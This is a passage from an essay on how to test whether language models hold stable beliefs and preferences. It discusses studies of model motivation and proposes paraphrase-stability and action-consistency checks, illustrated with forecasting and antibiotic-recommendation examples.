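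A commenter on the post suggests that the models may not have believed the story about the sponsor. The reply is that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same story and did have an effect, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief more often than suspicion. The second point is stronger, because a model could react to a mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone will fund them.

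Other studies find closer links between what models report and what they do. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate how motivated they were to perform various tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and their ratings correlated strongly with effort and performance. A reply in the comments on the post is that a model's rating of a task may just be a prediction of how well it will do. The competition avoids this problem because the task stays the same and only the outcome changes. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on performance. Preferences between outcomes may therefore influence some kinds of behaviour but not others.

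### What a better test would check

A better test of attitudes would first check that they are stable when the wording changes. They need not be perfectly stable, since people's answers also depend on how they are asked. A fairer standard compares the effect of wording with the effect of evidence. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will reopen, then lowers it to 50% after news of a strike. If paraphrasing the question moves the forecast by two points, we can usefully say that the model believed the bridge would probably reopen and became less sure after the news. If paraphrasing moves it by 25 points, there is no particular belief to attribute to the model.

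The test should also check whether the model's actions fit its stated beliefs. Wilder describes a way to do this from work with his student Khurram Yamin. A belief should contain all the information the agent has about an unknown fact, so once we know the belief, learning the fact shouldn't help us predict the action. Suppose a model states a 70% chance of infection for each of 200 patients, of whom 140 are infected. It should recommend antibiotics equally often for the infected patients and the others. If it does so for 90% of the infected and 50% of the rest, its choices depend on information that the stated 70% leaves out. According to Wilder, strong models nearly meet such conditions in simple decision tasks, and he thinks it is useful to describe them as having beliefs there. The probability and the recommendation should come from separate conversations, because a model given its own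 figure can match its action to it.

Finally, the attitudes should predict kinds of behaviour that researchers didn't use to infer them. The alphabetical program fails this test because its ranking predicts only more choices from the same list. Zhou and Ackerman's competition is a test of this sort, but it needs a comparison with what any model that imitates people would do. The most informative cases are those where a model's ranking differs from the usual human one. For example, if one model's choices rank saving giraffes above saving elephants and another's rank them the other way round, researchers could check whether the two recommend different charities to a user who hasn't mentioned either animal. A failed prediction wouldn't prove that the desire is absent, since a stronger one may have outweighed it. But that explanation could excuse any failure, so researchers would have to specify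 the competing desires, and when they should win, before running the test.
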